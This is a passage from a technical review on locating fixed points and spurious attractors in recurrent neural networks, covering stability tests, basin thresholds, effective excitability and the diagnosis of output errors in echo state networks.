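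Other studies use stricter tolerances. Sussillo and Barak used about 10⁻³⁰ for their flip-flop network. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) accepts values below 10⁻¹⁰, and *JEDI* (2026) uses 10⁻¹⁵ for a memory task and 10⁻⁹ for recordings from the motor cortex. No single value suits every network, because q depends on how far the network moves per step. With a leak rate of α, each step is α times as long and q is α² times as large. At α = 0.01, a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ is as loose as 10⁻² would be without leakage. Tightening the tolerance and continuing to minimize q from the same point is safer. Near a true fixed point, q keeps falling to the limit of numerical precision, but in the example above it stays at 1.2 × 10⁻⁷.

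Slow points are worth listing separately from attractors. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) explains that training covers only finite times, so there is no reason to expect a network to hold a state forever. Sussillo and Barak trained a network to output the average of the last two input pulses. It had only two true fixed points and stored the two values on a surface of slow points. A trial took about 30 seconds of simulated time, and they ran the network for 1,000 seconds to show the drift along the surface.

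### Merging duplicates

Many minimisations end at the same fixed point but give slightly different values for it. Ceni and colleagues first grouped their solutions by the number of unstable directions. They then ran k-means clustering, which divides points into a chosen number of clusters, within each group and kept the solution nearest to each cluster's centre. They chose the number of clusters with the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the spread within clusters with the distance between them.

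Grouping by stability first keeps an attractor from being clustered with a nearby saddle, which is a risk just after a fold has created the two. Two attractors that lie close together can still end up in one cluster, and a spurious attractor can then be left off the list.

A fixed merging distance makes this risk easier to control, but it has to be larger than the numerical error. At q = 10⁻⁶, the remaining step is 0.0014 long. For one neuron, the distance to the fixed point is roughly this step divided by 1 minus the slope. The distance is 0.0015 for a slope of 0.03 but 0.14 for a slope of 0.99, so weakly stable points need a much stricter tolerance on q before merging.

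Clustering also assumes that the fixed points are separate. In networks trained to judge whether a text is positive or negative, *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) found about 500 approximate fixed points per architecture, spread along a curve. Merging these into a few clusters would misrepresent a continuous memory as discrete states. An eigenvalue close to 1 at every point is a warning sign, because it means the state hardly moves along the curve.

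### Testing stability

At a fixed point of a tanh network without leakage, the Jacobian is J = DM, where D is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 − x_i². The fixed point is stable if all eigenvalues of J lie inside the unit circle. With leak rate α, the Jacobian becomes (1 − α)I + αDM. The leak rate doesn't move the fixed points, but it can change their stability. For example, a single neuron with a weight of −3 onto itself has a fixed point at zero. Without leakage, the eigenvalue there is −3, so the fixed point is unstable. With a leak rate of 0.4, the eigenvalue is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so it is stable.

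A small network with a flaw can serve as an example for the rest of the procedure. It has to remember the sign of the last pulse u, and its output is x:

x[k] = tanh(3x[k−1] + 0.5(y[k−1] + 1) + 4u[k])

y[k] = tanh(3y[k−1])

At u = 0 this network has nine fixed points. The second neuron does not depend on the first, so the Jacobian has a zero in its lower left corner and its eigenvalues are 3(1 − x²) and 3(1 − y²). At (−0.953, 0.995) they are 0.28 and 0.03, so this point is stable. At (−0.529, 0.995) they are 2.16 and 0.03, so this point is a saddle. By the same calculation, three of the other seven points are attractors, three are saddles and one repels in both directions.

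The eigenvalue test cannot decide cases where an eigenvalue is very close to 1, and a programming error in the Jacobian can make the test wrong at any point. One should therefore also start the network slightly away from each stable point, hold the input constant, and check that the network returns. Close to the point, the displacement is eventually multiplied at each step by the largest eigenvalue magnitude. Shrinking a thousandfold takes 6 steps if that magnitude is 0.28 but 687 steps if it is 0.99. The displacement may also grow at first, even near a stable point, so a short run can make a stable point look unstable or an unstable one look stable.

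### Labelling the attractors

The last step is to read out each attractor and compare it with the task. These are the four attractors in the example, each listed with the attractor the network settles into after a single pulse.

| Attractor | (x, y) | Output | After u = 1 | After u = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.995, −0.995) | 0.995 | A | B |
| B | (−0.995, −0.995) | −0.995 | A | B |
| C | (0.999, 0.995) | 0.999 | C | C |
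| D | (−0.953, 0.995) | −0.953 | C | D |

C is faulty, even though its output is more accurate than A's and all four attractors give outputs within 0.1 of the targets, 1 and −1. A pulse of −1 moves x from 0.999 to about −0.005, which is still on C's side of the saddle at −0.529, so the network returns to C and misses the pulse.

D is harder to judge. Its output is acceptable, both at rest and after either pulse, but a pulse of 1 takes it to C, where a pulse of −1 then gives the wrong output. Checking one pulse from each attractor is therefore not enough. The standard method for finding equivalent states in a finite-state machine solves this problem. It first groups attractors whose outputs match within the tolerance. It then splits any group whose members go to different groups after the same input, and repeats this until nothing changes. Here the first groups are {A, C} and {B, D}. A pulse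 of −1 separates A from C, and once A and C are in different groups, a pulse of 1 separates B from D. Only A and B behave as the task requires, so C and D are spurious.

Any count of spurious attractors should state the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01 instead of 0.1, D would fail on its output alone. In this example y receives no input, so pulses can't take the network from A or B to C or D. Labeling a state spurious therefore doesn't by itself mean that the network makes errors in use.

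### What a search from the task trajectory can miss

Ceni and colleagues sampled the task trajectory to explain what the network does during the task. This narrows the search. One of their hand-built networks has four neurons and 25 fixed points, but its flip-flop activity takes place among only 12 of those points, 4 attractors and 8 saddles.

Starting the search only from visited states focuses it on states that matter in use, but it can miss a spurious attractor that the sampled trajectory rarely or never approached. Suppose that only nearby starting states lead to a certain attractor and that the network spends 0.1% of its time in those states. A random sample of 500 states then has a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of missing the attractor, while a sample of 5,000 has a 0.7% chance. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) used 10,000 visited states.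 Deliberately including rare situations, such as every type of transition or the steps with unusual outputs, reduces the risk with less computation.

Random starting states can reveal attractors far from the trajectory, but in 500 dimensions even a very large sample leaves most of the space unexplored, and many of the attractors it finds may be irrelevant to the task. Small perturbations of known states are a sensible way to find the fixed points next to those states, but not to survey a network. The study of rhythm switching used this approach, starting from the average activity in each mode and five slightly perturbed copies of it. For spurious attractors, it makes sense to combine trajectory states with larger perturbations and random states, and to continue until new batches stop producing new attractors.

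In a tanh network with no bias terms and zero input, the negative of every fixed point is also a fixed point, so a search that finds one without the other is incomplete.

A search for zeros of q cannot find limit cycles (repeating sequences of states) or chaotic attractors from any starting state, because the network never stops moving on them. For example, a neuron with weight −3 and no leakage alternates between 0.995 and −0.995, but the only minimum of q is the unstable point at 0, so the search would find no attractor. Ceni and colleagues acknowledge that training may create other attracting regions and leave them to future work. Applying the same method to several steps at once can find short cycles. For example, both states in a cycle of length two are fixed points of F(F(x)).

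### Other ways to search

The simplest alternative is to simulate the network for a long time from many starting states. This finds stable cycles and chaotic attractors as well as fixed points, and it needs no gradient. Its chance of finding an attractor depends on how many starting states lie in that attractor's basin. It can't find saddles, but a spurious attractor is stable by definition, so simulation is enough for an initial list. Minimising q adds the saddles, which help locate the borders between basins. The two methods fail in different ways, and running both takes little compute for a network of moderate size.

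Simulation can also run for too long. The navigation study let its networks settle to find a continuous map of positions. After about 25 steps, the decoded position became less accurate because the states were drifting towards a few isolated fixed points irrelevant to the task.

For piecewise linear ReLU networks, Eisenmann and colleagues offer an exact search named SCYFI. It picks a linear region and solves the linear equation for the fixed point there. If the solution lies in that region, it is a true fixed point. If not, the search moves to the region in which the solution lies and tries again. For example, take a network with one state variable:

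z[k] = 0.5z[k−1] − 0.3 max(z[k−1], 0) + 1

For negative z, the equation z = 0.5z + 1 has the solution z = 2, which is not negative. The search therefore switches to the positive region, where z = 0.2z + 1 gives z = 1.25, which is positive and therefore a true fixed point.

SCYFI also finds cycles, by choosing one region for each step of the cycle. The model of a rodent neuron had 2²⁰ linear regions, so checking every combination of regions would be impossible, but SCYFI found a stable 39-step cycle that corresponded to the neuron's spiking. In tests with two state variables, the number of regions it searched before finding a cycle grew about linearly with the cycle's length. In larger networks with one known fixed point, this number grew with network size at a rate that depended on the eigenvalues, and the growth was polynomial or slower in the cases the paper calls reasonable.

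Each solution is exact, but the list may be incomplete. Eisenmann and colleagues show that the search almost surely succeeds with enough random restarts, but they don't say how many a particular network needs. They also prove that the search takes at most linear time under conditions that require the norms of the two weight matrices to add up to less than 1. A network that meets these conditions has only one attractor, so the linear-time guarantee doesn't apply to any network with a spurious attractor alongside a correct one.

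One can find every fixed point of a network if it is low-rank and piecewise linear. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) proves an upper limit on how many linear systems one has to solve to do this. The limit is lower than the number of linear regions because a low-rank network can reach only some of them. In one example, this analytic search found all 17 fixed points, while an approximate method with the same number of matrix inversions generally missed some. The search needs more computation as rank grows and can be impractical even at moderate rank.

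In *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, Katz and Reggia (2016) aim to find all the fixed points of more general networks. A directional fiber is a curve of states at which the step F(x) − x points along one chosen line. Fixed points also lie on this curve because their step is zero, so one can follow the curve numerically and note where the step vanishes. But the curve can have several separate branches, and following one won't reveal fixed points on another. Eisenmann and colleagues object that this method and minimising q often scale poorly with network size, give only approximate solutions and are not designed for cycles.

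For echo state networks, one can also scan a grid of possible outputs for solutions of Rivkind and Barak's condition G(z) = z. With two outputs, a 201 by 201 grid requires 40,401 short simulations. The scan covers outputs that never occurred in the task, but it can miss fixed points between grid points.

### Large and gated networks

Software makes the standard search easy to run. FixedPointFinder, a toolbox that Golub and Sussillo released in 2018, supports PyTorch and TensorFlow, according to Ecosyste.ms' *FixedPointFinder* entry, and *JEDI* uses a modified version. The CANNs library offers a similar tool for JAX models, with a default tolerance of 10⁻¹² and at most 5,000 iterations.

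As the network grows, memory becomes a problem before the basic update does. BFGS stores a matrix with one row and one column per neuron, which is small for 500 neurons but takes 800 megabytes in double precision for 10,000. The limited-memory version, which the rhythm-switching study used, stores only a few vectors. Computing all eigenvalues of the Jacobian also becomes slow, since the work grows with the cube of the number of neurons. Testing stability requires only the largest eigenvalue magnitude, which power iteration can estimate by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Jacobian. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) does this with automatic differentiation, without writing out the Jacobian.

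In a gated network, x must contain everything the network carries from one step to the next. For a long short-term memory network (LSTM), this means both the hidden state and the cell state. An almost closed gate also makes q small even far from a fixed point. If a gate lets through only 0.001 of a proposed change of size 1, the state moves by 0.001 and q is 5 × 10⁻⁷, which would pass a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. A long simulation can separate such cases from true attractors.

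Except in the low-rank case, these methods cannot prove that a network has no further attractors. Comparing several networks trained on the same task gives some indirect evidence. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* reports that such networks have different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points, so an attractor that appears in only one of them would be suspicious. The rule has exceptions, since Ceni and colleagues obtained some flip-flop networks with additional attractors and some without.

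### When the input never stays constant

Many tasks have no periods without input. Ceni (2021), in *Interpreting multi-stable behaviour in input-driven recurrent neural networks*, considers the usual assumption of zero input unrealistic for demanding applications. If the input changes slowly or takes only a few values, one can still repeat the search for stable states at each value.

*Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* applies a version of this to the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that classifies images over a series of internal steps. It holds the network's changing memory fixed at each step and computes the fixed point for that moment. The network's state followed these moving points with a delay of one step. This worked because the attraction was strong, with a median largest eigenvalue magnitude of 0.15. With a magnitude of 0.99, the state would lag far behind the momentary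 fixed points, which would then predict it poorly. An untrained version also had only stable fixed points, so the attraction came from the architecture rather than from training. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) note that when a network has several fixed points, it is also difficult to decide which one to use to describe the dynamics at a given moment.

Ceni and colleagues define the echo index of an input-driven network as the number of stable responses that coexist under one input sequence, so the input doesn't have to be frozen. A response is a path of states that follows the network's update rule at every past and future step, and it is stable if it attracts nearby states at a rate that doesn't depend on when they start.

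For the neuron with weight 3, the echo index depends on the input. If the weighted input never exceeds 1.3 in magnitude, a neuron that starts above 0.82 stays above 0.82, and one that starts below −0.82 stays below −0.82. There are two stable responses, so the index is 2. A weighted input of 6 takes every possible state to at least 0.995. If such pulses keep arriving, all starting states converge to the same path and the index is 1. Ceni and colleagues prove more generally that several responses can persist under small inputs, while large enough inputs leave only one. The index can therefore change without any change in the weights, which they identify as a possible source of errors.

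One can estimate the echo index by running the network from many starting states with the same realistic input sequence, discarding the start of each run and counting the distinct paths that remain. The two uncoupled neurons from the first section have four attractors at zero input but an echo index of 1 when pulses keep arriving on both channels, because each pulse erases the old value. The flawed network with attractors A to D has an index of 2 if pulses of both signs keep arriving. The response with negative y is correct, but the one with positive y misses single pulses of −1.

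If the paths have different outputs although the task allows only one, at least one output is wrong. But an index of 1 does not rule out spurious attractors, because pulses can move the network into a spurious attractor and later pulses can move it out again within a single stable response.

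## Which stable states ordinary inputs can reach

A spurious attractor causes errors only if the network reaches it. A pulse u moves the state from x to tanh(Mx + W_in u) in one step. The input then returns to zero, and the network settles at the attractor whose basin it is now in. A pulse can therefore bring the network to a spurious attractor by putting the state anywhere in its basin, even far from the attractor itself. If no pulse in the task does this, as with attractors C and D in the previous section, the attractor causes no errors unless noise pushes the state into its basin.

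### A memory that sticks halfway

In the two-neuron network that Ceni and colleagues designed by hand for the two-bit flip-flop, the neurons x and y excite each other with a strength set by b:

x[k] = tanh(3x[k−1] + 3b y[k−1] + 6u[k])

y[k] = tanh(3b x[k−1] + 3y[k−1] + 6v[k])

As an illustration that is not part of their study, suppose this network has to remember one bit instead of two, with (1, 1) for the positive value and (−1, −1) for the negative one. The output is the average of the two neurons, and pulses arrive only at x, through u. Any attractor near (−1, 1) or (1, −1) is then spurious.

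The table follows the network through a single negative pulse for two values of b.

| Step | u | State at b = 0.2 | State at b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0.998, 0.998) | (1.000, 1.000) |
| 1 | −1 | (−0.984, 0.998) | (−0.834, 1.000) |
| 2 | 0 | (−0.982, 0.984) | (−0.606, 0.905) |
| 3 | 0 | (−0.982, 0.982) | (−0.186, 0.925) |
| 4 | 0 | (−0.982, 0.982) | (0.804, 0.985) |
| 5 | 0 | (−0.982, 0.982) | (1.000, 1.000) |

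At b = 0.2, the summed input to x during the pulse is 3 × 0.998 + 0.6 × 0.998 − 6, or about −2.41, and tanh(−2.41) is −0.984. The other neuron gets no pulse and stays at 0.998. The border of the basin of (1, 1) passes through a saddle at (−0.303, 0.992), so the pulse moves the state well past that border, but into the wrong basin. The network settles at (−0.982, 0.982), where its output is zero.

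Further negative pulses can only push x closer to −1, which lowers the summed input to y by at most 0.6, well short of the 1.303 at which y would lose its positive state. A positive pulse takes the network back to (1, 1). Pulses on x alone can therefore never make a network that starts at (1, 1) store the negative value.

The same two spurious attractors would be harmless if each pulse went to both neurons. A negative pulse would then take (0.998, 0.998) to (−0.984, −0.984), from which the network settles at (−0.998, −0.998). This would change which neurons receive the pulse but not the weights between them, so the attractors and basins would stay the same.

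### Removing the attractor without repairing the switch

Increasing b removes the spurious attractors, which lie at (−a, a) and (a, −a), where a = tanh(3(1 − b)a). They are stable as long as 3(1 + b)(1 − a²) is below 1, which holds up to b ≈ 0.479, close to the 0.47 that Ceni and colleagues give. By the conditions in their appendix, five fixed points remain at b = 0.6. One of these, at (−0.659, 0.659), has become a saddle, so the network can't settle there after an ordinary disturbance. This contradicts their description of the stable points and neighbouring saddles annihilating one another at the limit.

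Without external input, the summed inputs to the two neurons add up to 3(1 + b)(x + y). Because tanh is odd and increasing, x + y keeps its sign from one step to the next. Only two attractors are left, so the network goes to (1, 1) if x + y is positive and to (−1, −1) if it is negative.

After the pulse at b = 0.6, x + y = −0.834 + 1.000 = 0.166. Because this is positive, the output drops to 0.08 but then rises, and is back at 1 four steps later. The network no longer gets stuck, but it misses the switch. The larger b has only replaced one error with another, though someone who just counted attractors would conclude that it had repaired the memory.

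The outcome also depends on the timing of the pulses. If a second negative pulse arrives one step after the first, it takes the state to (−1.000, 0.905). The sum is now negative, and the network goes to (−1, −1) as it should. A second pulse two or three steps after the first also completes the switch, but one four steps after fails because x has already recovered to 0.804. In the flip-flop simulations, where a pulse arrived with probability 0.1 at each step, about a third of pulses had another one within the next four steps (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34). Testing only single pulses from rest would miss these cases.

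### Excitability thresholds

The size of a push gives a first indication of which attractors the network can reach. An excitable connection of amplitude δ exists from attractor p to attractor q if some state within distance δ of p lies in the basin of q. The excitability threshold δ_th(p, q) is the smallest such amplitude (strictly an infimum, since the basin may not include its border), and it equals the distance from p to the basin of q. For a given amplitude, the attractors form a directed graph, with an arrow from p to q whenever δ_th(p, q) is below that amplitude. The excitable network attractor is this graph together with the dynamics it describes.

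At b = 0.6 in the example, the basin of (−1, −1) is everything below the line x + y = 0, so the threshold from (1, 1) is the distance to that line, 1.41. The failed pulse moved the state by 1.83, which exceeds the threshold, but it moved only x, and the border is 2.00 away in that direction. A push larger than the threshold can therefore fail if it is in the wrong direction. This is a serious limitation with 500 neurons, because the shortest way out of a basin may run in a direction that no input uses.

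Ceni and colleagues therefore define a second, input-driven threshold, δ_inp(p, q). It is the distance from p to the nearest state in the basin of q that the task's inputs can produce from p in one step. δ_inp is never smaller than δ_th, because both are minimum distances to the same basin and δ_inp is taken over only some of the states used for δ_th.

When b = 0.2 and pulses arrive on x alone, inputs can produce only three states from (1, 1): the attractor itself, a point slightly closer to the corner, and (−0.984, 0.998).

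| From (1, 1) at b = 0.2 | δ_th | δ_inp |
|---|---|---|
| to the spurious state near (−1, 1) | at most 1.30 | 1.98 |
| to the required state (−1, −1) | 1.41 | infinite |

The ordinary thresholds for reaching the spurious state and the required state are nearly the same, and a pulse of length 1.98 exceeds both. But the input-driven thresholds show that a pulse can move the network to the spurious state and not to the required one.

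Noise keeps a running network from resting exactly at p. Ceni and colleagues therefore also define the set of states that inputs can produce from anywhere in a small ball around p, with a radius that depends on the noise. The ball includes small fluctuations but not the states a few steps after an earlier pulse, so the definition does not cover the double pulses described above.

For reliable switching, Ashwin, Fadera and Postlethwaite (2024), in their review *Network attractors and nonlinear dynamics of neural computation*, recommend a threshold larger than the effect of noise and smaller than the input. This is sensible for a connection the task requires, but the threshold for a connection to a spurious attractor should be larger than the inputs too. They add that noise can still cause a switch if the network runs for long enough, so a high threshold makes such errors rare but not impossible.

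### Estimating the thresholds with a grid

One can draw the basins of attraction for the two-neuron network. For larger networks, Ceni and colleagues sample the region around each attractor that input pulses push the state into. Their procedure starts from a list of attractors and a recording of the network running.

1. At every step with a pulse, subtract the state just before the pulse from the state just after it.
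2. For each attractor p, keep the differences that start close to p and find their principal components, which are the directions in which they vary most. Keep the few components that account for nearly all of the variation. Together with p, they define the local switching subspace.
3. Place a cube in this subspace, centred on p and wide enough to include the states the pulses produced (projected onto the subspace). Fill it with a regular grid of points.
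4. Start the network from each grid point with zero input, run it until it settles, and record the attractor it reaches.

The estimated threshold from p to q is the smallest distance from p to a grid point whose run ends at q. If a run ends somewhere that isn't on the list of attractors, the original search missed something.

The grid also shows how much room each basin takes up. Let ν be the number of grid points that end at q, divided by the number that end anywhere other than p. The effective excitability of the connection is

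β = ν / δ

where δ is the estimated threshold. It is high when the basin of q is close to p and takes up much of the space outside p's own basin.

In the two-neuron network with b = 0, each basin is one quadrant of the plane, so β can be calculated without a simulation. A square with side 4 centred on the attractor at (0.995, 0.995) extends from −1.005 to 2.995 in both directions. The attractor's own basin covers 56.1% of the square, and the other three cover the remaining 43.9%.

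| Destination | Share of the square | ν | δ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | 18.8% | 0.43 | 0.995 | 0.43 |
| (1, −1) | 18.8% | 0.43 | 0.995 | 0.43 |
| (−1, −1) | 6.3% | 0.14 | 1.41 | 0.10 |

The two-bit flip-flop requires the connections in the first two rows. The third row's connections would change both bits at once, and their β is about a quarter as large.

β is useful for ranking connections, but it is not the probability that the network will use one. A pulse on one channel never takes this network from (1, 1) to (−1, −1), so the true frequency of that switch is zero, not a quarter of the others. β also depends on the size of the cube. With edges of length 3 instead of 4, it falls from 0.10 to 0.07 for the unwanted connection and rises from 0.43 to 0.46 for the wanted ones. One should therefore compare values of β only between cubes of similar size.

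Basins with the same β can also pose very different risks. A basin with ν = 0.1 at a distance of δ = 0.2 has a β of 0.5, as does one with ν = 0.5 at a distance of δ = 1. Weak noise is more likely to push the network into the nearby basin, while a large pulse in a random direction is more likely to push it into the bigger one. Reporting ν and δ along with β distinguishes these cases.

The estimated threshold has a similar weakness. Ceni and colleagues use it to estimate δ_inp, but the grid covers the whole cube, including states that no pulse produces. In the two-neuron network, pulses on both channels span the entire plane, so the grid measures δ_th. By their own definition, the two thresholds differ there for a task with only five possible inputs, although they conclude that the thresholds coincide. In the example with b = 0.2, adding pulses on y gives two more reachable states, and the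 nearest reachable state in a neighbouring basin is still 1.98 away.

### What the grid costs and what it misses

A grid with n points along each edge of a d-dimensional cube has n^d points, so the number of runs grows exponentially with the dimension of the subspace. For their small networks, Ceni and colleagues used 223 points per edge in two dimensions, which makes 49,729 runs for each attractor. The same density would take about 11 million runs in three dimensions and 550 billion in five. The method is practical only because the pulses of the flip-flop task move the state in few directions. A task with many input channels may need a subspace with many more dimensions, and Ceni and colleagues leave this to be assessed case by case.

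The usual way to save computation is to use a coarser grid, which can miss small basins. In the small networks, neighbouring grid points are 0.018 apart. For networks with 500 neurons, Ceni and colleagues used a three-dimensional cube with edges of length 18 and 12 points per edge, so neighbouring points are 1.6 apart. If the part of a basin inside this cube were a ball of radius 0.5, it would have a 12% chance of containing a grid point. They acknowledge that the grid misses basins that are too small, but argue that these basins are irrelevant at the numerical precision they chose.

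That argument holds for pushes in random directions, but not for pulses. Pulses on the same channel, starting from the same attractor, move the network to almost the same state each time. If that state lies in a spurious attractor's small basin, every such pulse leads to the spurious attractor, even though the grid may show no connection. A coarse grid also tends to overestimate thresholds, because the nearest grid point in a basin is usually further from p than the basin's edge.

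Running the actual pulses closes most of this gap and takes very little compute. With four task attractors and four kinds of pulse, 16 runs are enough to test each pulse from each attractor. Each new attractor found this way requires four more runs, and the process ends when no new ones appear. A long recording with randomly timed pulses adds the cases in which a pulse arrives before the network has settled. The grid is still needed to measure how close these landing points are to a border, and hence how small a change would make a pulse lead to the wrong state.

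### Thresholds in two designed networks

Ceni and colleagues tested their procedure on networks whose attractors they already knew. For the two-neuron network, they found a threshold of 0.49 for moving from the states near (−1, 1) and (1, −1) to a neighbouring state, and 1.39 for returning from (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The threshold for the unwanted jump between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) was 1.42. They don't restate b for this run, but two of the attractors lie at (0.97, −0.97) and (−0.97, 0.97), which implies that b is between about 0.25 and 0.30.

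The difference between 0.49 and 1.39 comes from the coupling. As b grows, the basins of (−1, 1) and (1, −1) shrink and those of the other two states expand. It becomes easier to leave the former and harder to get back to them. Ceni and colleagues estimate that the two thresholds add up to about 2, which would make the second one 1.51 rather than 1.39. The estimate fails here because all four basins meet at the origin, which is 1.41 from (1, 1), so no threshold from (1, 1) can be larger than that. (The reported 1.42 is within the spacing of the grid.)

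The highest threshold for a required switch is only 0.03 below the threshold for the forbidden one. If pushes came from all directions, hardly any amplitude would allow every required switch and rule out the forbidden one. Ceni and colleagues nevertheless report that the network performs the two-bit task without errors, with pulses that move the state much further than 1.42. The direction of the pulses keeps the state out of the wrong basin.

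In the two-neuron design, b can't lower all the thresholds together. The second network uses two neurons for each bit to solve this problem. One pair follows

x[k] = tanh(1.1x[k−1] + 4y[k−1])

y[k] = tanh(−s x[k−1] + 4y[k−1] + u[k])

and x is the output. Each pair has two attractors, near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a saddle next to each. Increasing s moves both saddles towards their attractors, until they meet in a fold at s ≈ 2.15. At s = 2, the positive attractor is at (1.000, 0.944) and its saddle is at (0.999, 0.734). A pulse of −1 lowers y to 0.652, just past the saddle, while x stays at 1.000. The pair then moves to the negative attractor, and x changes sign four steps after the pulse. The output is wrong during this delay, but no spurious attractor is involved.

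For two bits, the complete network consists of two such pairs. Its thresholds were about 0.83 for all wanted connections and 1.19 for the unwanted ones. A push that changes both bits at once has to cross two borders at right angles, so it must be √2 times as long as a push that changes one. That gives a threshold of 1.17, close to the 1.19 reported. The effective excitability of the unwanted connections was also very low. Ceni and colleagues don't give the value of s for these results. It can't have been 2, because the nearest saddle would then be only 0.21 from the attractor and the thresholds would be much lower.

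This network also shows why the procedure starts from differences across pulses. Its fixed points lie close to a plane, with two principal components accounting for more than 96% of the variance among them. The pulses act on the second neuron of each pair and push the state out of that plane, and none of the four local switching subspaces is aligned with it. A grid placed in the plane would therefore sample the wrong region.

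These tests show that the procedure recovers a known structure in two or four dimensions. Both networks have exactly the attractors the task requires, so the tests don't show how well the procedure detects a connection to a spurious attractor.

### Spurious transitions and complete networks

Once the thresholds are known, one can ask whether any push up to a certain size can move a network into a spurious attractor. Fadera and Ashwin (2024) define terms for this question in *Arbitrary sensitive transitions in recurrent neural networks*. They study continuous-time networks whose weights are chosen so that the attractors and connections match a given directed graph. A spurious transition is a move from a planned attractor to an unplanned one. A network with no spurious transitions is a complete realisation of the graph. A realisation is almost complete if the starting states that lead to spurious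 transitions have zero volume, so that a push drawn at random has zero probability of causing one.

The formal definition of "almost complete" with amplitude δ requires that all states within distance δ of each planned attractor, except a set of zero volume, either return to that attractor or go to another if the graph has an arrow from it to the other. This is stricter than avoiding unplanned attractors. In the two-bit flip-flop, for example, a jump from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) ends at a planned attractor, but the graph has no arrow for it.

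In the one-bit example with b = 0.2, the basin of the spurious state begins at most 1.30 from (1, 1), and that of (−1, −1) begins at 1.41. Any amplitude large enough for the required switch also allows the spurious one, so the memory is not almost complete at any useful amplitude. At b = 0.6 it is almost complete at every amplitude. It is not strictly complete, because a state exactly on the line x + y = 0 ends at a saddle or at the origin, but almost-completeness allows this exception because a line has no area. This network still ignores a single negative pulse. Almost-completeness limits which states pushes can reach, but it doesn't guarantee that the task's inputs cause the required switches.

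Fadera and Ashwin describe how an unplanned state can arise even in a carefully designed network. Their example has three planned states, each with one active neuron, and arrows from state 1 to states 2 and 3. To leave state 1, a push has to raise neuron 2 or neuron 3 past a threshold, say 0.10. A push that raises both past the threshold makes both neurons active, and the network settles in a fourth state that is not in the graph. Such a push needs an amplitude of at least 0.141, which is √2 times the minimum for raising a single neuron past the threshold. The network is therefore almost complete for any amplitude between 0.10 and 0.141, and Fadera and Ashwin prove this for all the graphs their construction covers. They also note that stronger inhibition between neurons 2 and 3 removes the fourth state altogether.

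In simulations reported in *Excitable networks for finite state computation with continuous time recurrent neural networks*, Ashwin and Postlethwaite (2021) saw a network enter states outside its design without any unusual input. They designed the network, which had ten neurons, for a randomly generated graph with ten states and let weak noise drive it from state to state. With inhibition of −0.3 between neurons whose states had no arrow between them in the graph, only one neuron was active at a time. Without this inhibition, neurons 1 and 5 became active together at about time 55, and a third neuron joined at about time 250. The comparison is suggestive but not controlled, because each condition was run only once and some of the other weights were redrawn for each run. Ashwin and Postlethwaite found the same effect when they systematically varied the inhibition in a smaller, four-state network.

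The unplanned states in both studies follow from a known design, but the distinction between reachable and unreachable states also applies to trained networks. Fadera and Ashwin expect systematic errors when a spurious attractor has an unusually low threshold and a large basin, the two conditions that make β high. They cite as examples the errors in trained echo state networks, including the 500-neuron case of Ceni and colleagues, but report no new experiments on how often trained networks meet both conditions.

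## Tracing an output error to a spurious attractor

Diagnosis starts from a wrong output in a recording and works back to its cause, whereas the methods so far start from a network and predict which errors it could make. Ceni and colleagues diagnosed an error in one flip-flop network, and the claim that spurious attractors cause errors in trained networks rests largely on that case.

### The error near step 13,200

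The network had 500 neurons and was trained on a sequence of 50,000 steps with a pulse probability of 0.1. Its random weights came from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1, and 95% of the possible connections within the reservoir were missing. The MSE was of the order of 10⁻³, but around step 13,200 the output was visibly wrong. The network gave about (−0.84, −0.40) when the target was (−1, −1).

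Ceni and colleagues searched for the network's stable fixed points and found two more than the four that the task requires. The task attractor for (−1, −1) had an output of (−1.03, −1.07), which is close enough for most purposes. One of the extra attractors had an output of (−0.84, −0.40). The connection from the task attractor to this spurious one had a relatively high effective excitability, so the spurious basin was close to the task attractor, took up much of the region around it, or both. Ceni and colleagues conclude that the network moved along this connection, causing the visible error.

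The other extra attractor must be the mirror image of the first, with an output of (0.84, 0.40), because the four task attractors already form two mirror pairs. The same fault should therefore occur when the target is (1, 1).

If the network was resting at the task attractor for (−1, −1) and the target did not change, then under the task's rules the pulse that triggered the move was either (−1, 0) or (0, −1), and it should have had no effect. The hand-built two-neuron network returns to its attractor after a repeated pulse like this, but here the pulse would have carried the state into another basin. Ceni and colleagues do not name the pulse in their text, and in the plot's caption they call the event an incorrect switch. That could also mean that the network came straight from (1, −1) or (−1, 1), in which case a different connection was responsible.

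### Surrogate states

Ceni and colleagues describe both extra attractors as surrogates for the correct ones. A network in a surrogate state has an inaccurate output but still responds consistently to later pulses. For example, the pulse (1, 0) should move the network from (−0.84, −0.40) to the task attractor for (1, −1), and the pulse (0, 1) should move it to the one for (−1, 1), as they would from (−1, −1).

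The one-bit memory with b = 0.2 in the previous section has a surrogate of this kind. After a negative pulse, the network still stores the bit but settles at an output of 0 instead of −1. The next positive pulse moves the output to 1, as it should.

The evidence for surrogates in the 500-neuron network is that the connections from the spurious attractors to the correct ones had higher effective excitabilities. This makes it likely that the network returns to a correct attractor, but effective excitability counts grid points, not pulses, so a high value for the connection to (1, −1) does not show that the pulse (1, 0) leads there. Four short simulations from the spurious attractor, one for each kind of pulse, would show where each pulse leads, and by symmetry the results would also apply to the attractor's mirror image.

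If the surrogate works as described, each error is brief. A positive pulse on either channel arrives with a probability of 0.05 per step, so an episode lasts 20 steps on average if only positive pulses end it, and 10 if negative pulses end it too. Such short episodes barely raise the average error over a long test.

Both signs in (−0.84, −0.40) are right, so whether it is an error depends on how the output is used. If the outputs control how far two valves open, with −1 for closed and 1 for fully open, the second valve is 30% open when it should be closed. Even if only the signs matter, this state is less safe than the task attractor, because a disturbance of 0.40 in the second output is enough to reverse its sign. At the task attractor, it would take a disturbance of 1.07.

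### A procedure for tracing an error

This case suggests a general procedure for tracing a recorded error to a spurious attractor. The procedure requires a list of the network's attractors and its complete internal state at every step, which for an echo state network means the values of all neurons.

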